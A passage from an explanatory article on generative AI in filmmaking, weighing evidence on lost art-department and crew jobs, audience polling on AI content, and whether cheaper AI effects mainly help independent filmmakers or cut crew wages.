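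Membership of the Art Directors Guild fell 15%, from 3,492 in 2022 to 2,966 in 2025, according to Ground News. Its members do the kind of visual planning that image generators can imitate, and the guild regards generative AI as a significant threat. Speakers at the Venice symposium also named art departments among the areas where jobs were at risk, Screen Daily reported.

Most of that fall probably has other causes. Actors and writers were on strike for much of 2023, and studios made fewer shows afterwards. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, motion picture employment in Los Angeles County fell by around 30%, from about 142,000 at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 two years later. In May 2024 the guild suspended a training scheme for production designers because about 75% of its members were out of work, and AI video tools were still too crude then to have caused that.

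Union membership totals are also slow to reflect lost work. An illustrator who has lost half her jobs to FLUX may keep paying dues for years in the hope that work picks up. Members may also leave for unrelated reasons, such as retiring or moving to another city.

The best-known attempt to measure AI's own effect on jobs is a late 2023 survey of 300 leaders of entertainment companies, which the consulting firm CVL Economics conducted for the Animation Guild and other groups. Three-quarters said that generative AI had helped eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. The firm estimated that such changes would affect about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years.

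That question groups very different events together, since "consolidation" could mean that a company dismissed an artist or that it gave two part-time tasks to one person who stayed. The groups that paid for the survey also represent people who expect to lose work. The 204,000 figure was a forecast based on executives' expectations, so it should not be quoted as a count of people who lost jobs, even now that the three years are nearly over.

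AI may still have done harm. It was spreading through a business that had already shrunk, which makes its effect hard to isolate but also worse for the people concerned. A storyboard artist who lost a job to software in 2026 had to compete with many unemployed colleagues for the remaining jobs, whereas in a busy year she could have found another.

### What audiences think

Viewers are wary of AI in film, although the better polling is about AI in general. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people, and 53% were not confident that they could.

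Those answers support labels more clearly than they support a ban. Pew did not ask whether people would refuse to see a film with 100 AI shots, and someone can want to know whether a film used AI without intending to avoid it. The viewer who checked the credits of *Young Washington* for AI artists did want to avoid it, and he told other people not to go. But he chose to speak up because he was unhappy, like nearly everyone in a social media backlash, so his reaction may not be typical of audiences.

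Using AI does not seem to make people like it in films. Cheng (2026), in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, reported in November that younger audiences had taken up AI themselves while many still opposed its use in entertainment. These attitudes are consistent, since a student may be happy to have a chatbot fix her essay and still feel cheated when a film she paid to watch has an AI-generated battle scene.

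When D'Silva wrote about *Young Washington*, 61% of critics' reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were positive. That score is weak evidence about the AI, because a critic could dislike the script or overlook flaws in the muskets, and no version of the film without the AI shots exists for comparison. A fairer test would show viewers the same scene, tell half of them that it contains AI, and compare their ratings. This would separate dislike of the AI label from dislike of the images, which reactions to this film do not distinguish.

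### Whether cheaper effects help small films

McCreary hopes AI will let independent filmmakers show things they could never afford. The French director Kévin Mendiboure is an example. For ten years he had the idea for *Catacombs*, a short film set in a ruined Paris, but couldn't make it. Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, reports that he finally made it alone, using 3,229 AI generations over 242 hours. This still took a lot of work, since 242 hours is about six weeks of full-time work and a short film has far fewer than 3,229 shots.

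*Catacombs* was never going to hire an effects crew, so its use of AI took no effects jobs. The argument that AI displaces no one is weaker for a film that already has a budget. Mike Bennion, a finalist in an AI film competition in Venice, told Semafor that the makers of a Hollywood film in production had run short of money and asked him whether AI could fill the gap more cheaply. *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival* (Angelo, 2026) does not name the film because Bennion was sworn to secrecy. Without AI, the producers might have paid an effects company for the shots they needed or cut the scenes.

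Kent Sanderson, the chief executive of the independent distributor Bleecker Street, expects AI to lower production costs. Crew members reply that those costs are usually people's wages. This is broadly right, since even the money spent on a location goes largely to drivers, caterers, carpenters and hotel staff. Supporters of AI can answer that a cheaper film is more likely to get made, and that a film with half the usual crew still pays more in wages than one that is never made.

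Erwin's *Moses* gives a rough idea of how much work crews could lose to AI. A crew of 100 working for five days does 500 days of work. If a conventional shoot would have needed the same crew for two months, or about 40 working days, it would have provided 4,000 days of work. If AI really halved the budget, Amazon could make two such series for the price of one, but the two shoots would still provide only 1,000 days. The studio would have to make eight series to give the crew as much work as before.

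The two months are an assumption, and the calculation leaves out people who work after the shoot. If the crew's days fell by seven-eighths and the budget only by half, much of the money must have gone to the cast, the AI artists and the companies that supply the software and computing. Some of that is still wages, but a set carpenter can't easily become an AI artist, and *Young Washington* needed only five AI artists.

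Erwin told TheWrap that AI is "the only way to bring jobs back to LA". He may be right that it can bring work there. A desert epic that would have been shot abroad without AI gave 100 people in Los Angeles a week's work they would not otherwise have had, but drivers and extras at the foreign location would have lost much more than a week's work.

Cheaper production benefits crews overall only if it leads to enough extra films. A streaming service may prefer to keep the savings, because it has a limited number of subscribers with limited time to watch. Small producers are more likely to spend the savings on another film, because they are usually held back by a lack of money. The argument for cheap effects is therefore much more convincing from people like Mendiboure, who employ hardly anyone, than from a studio that could have paid for the crew.
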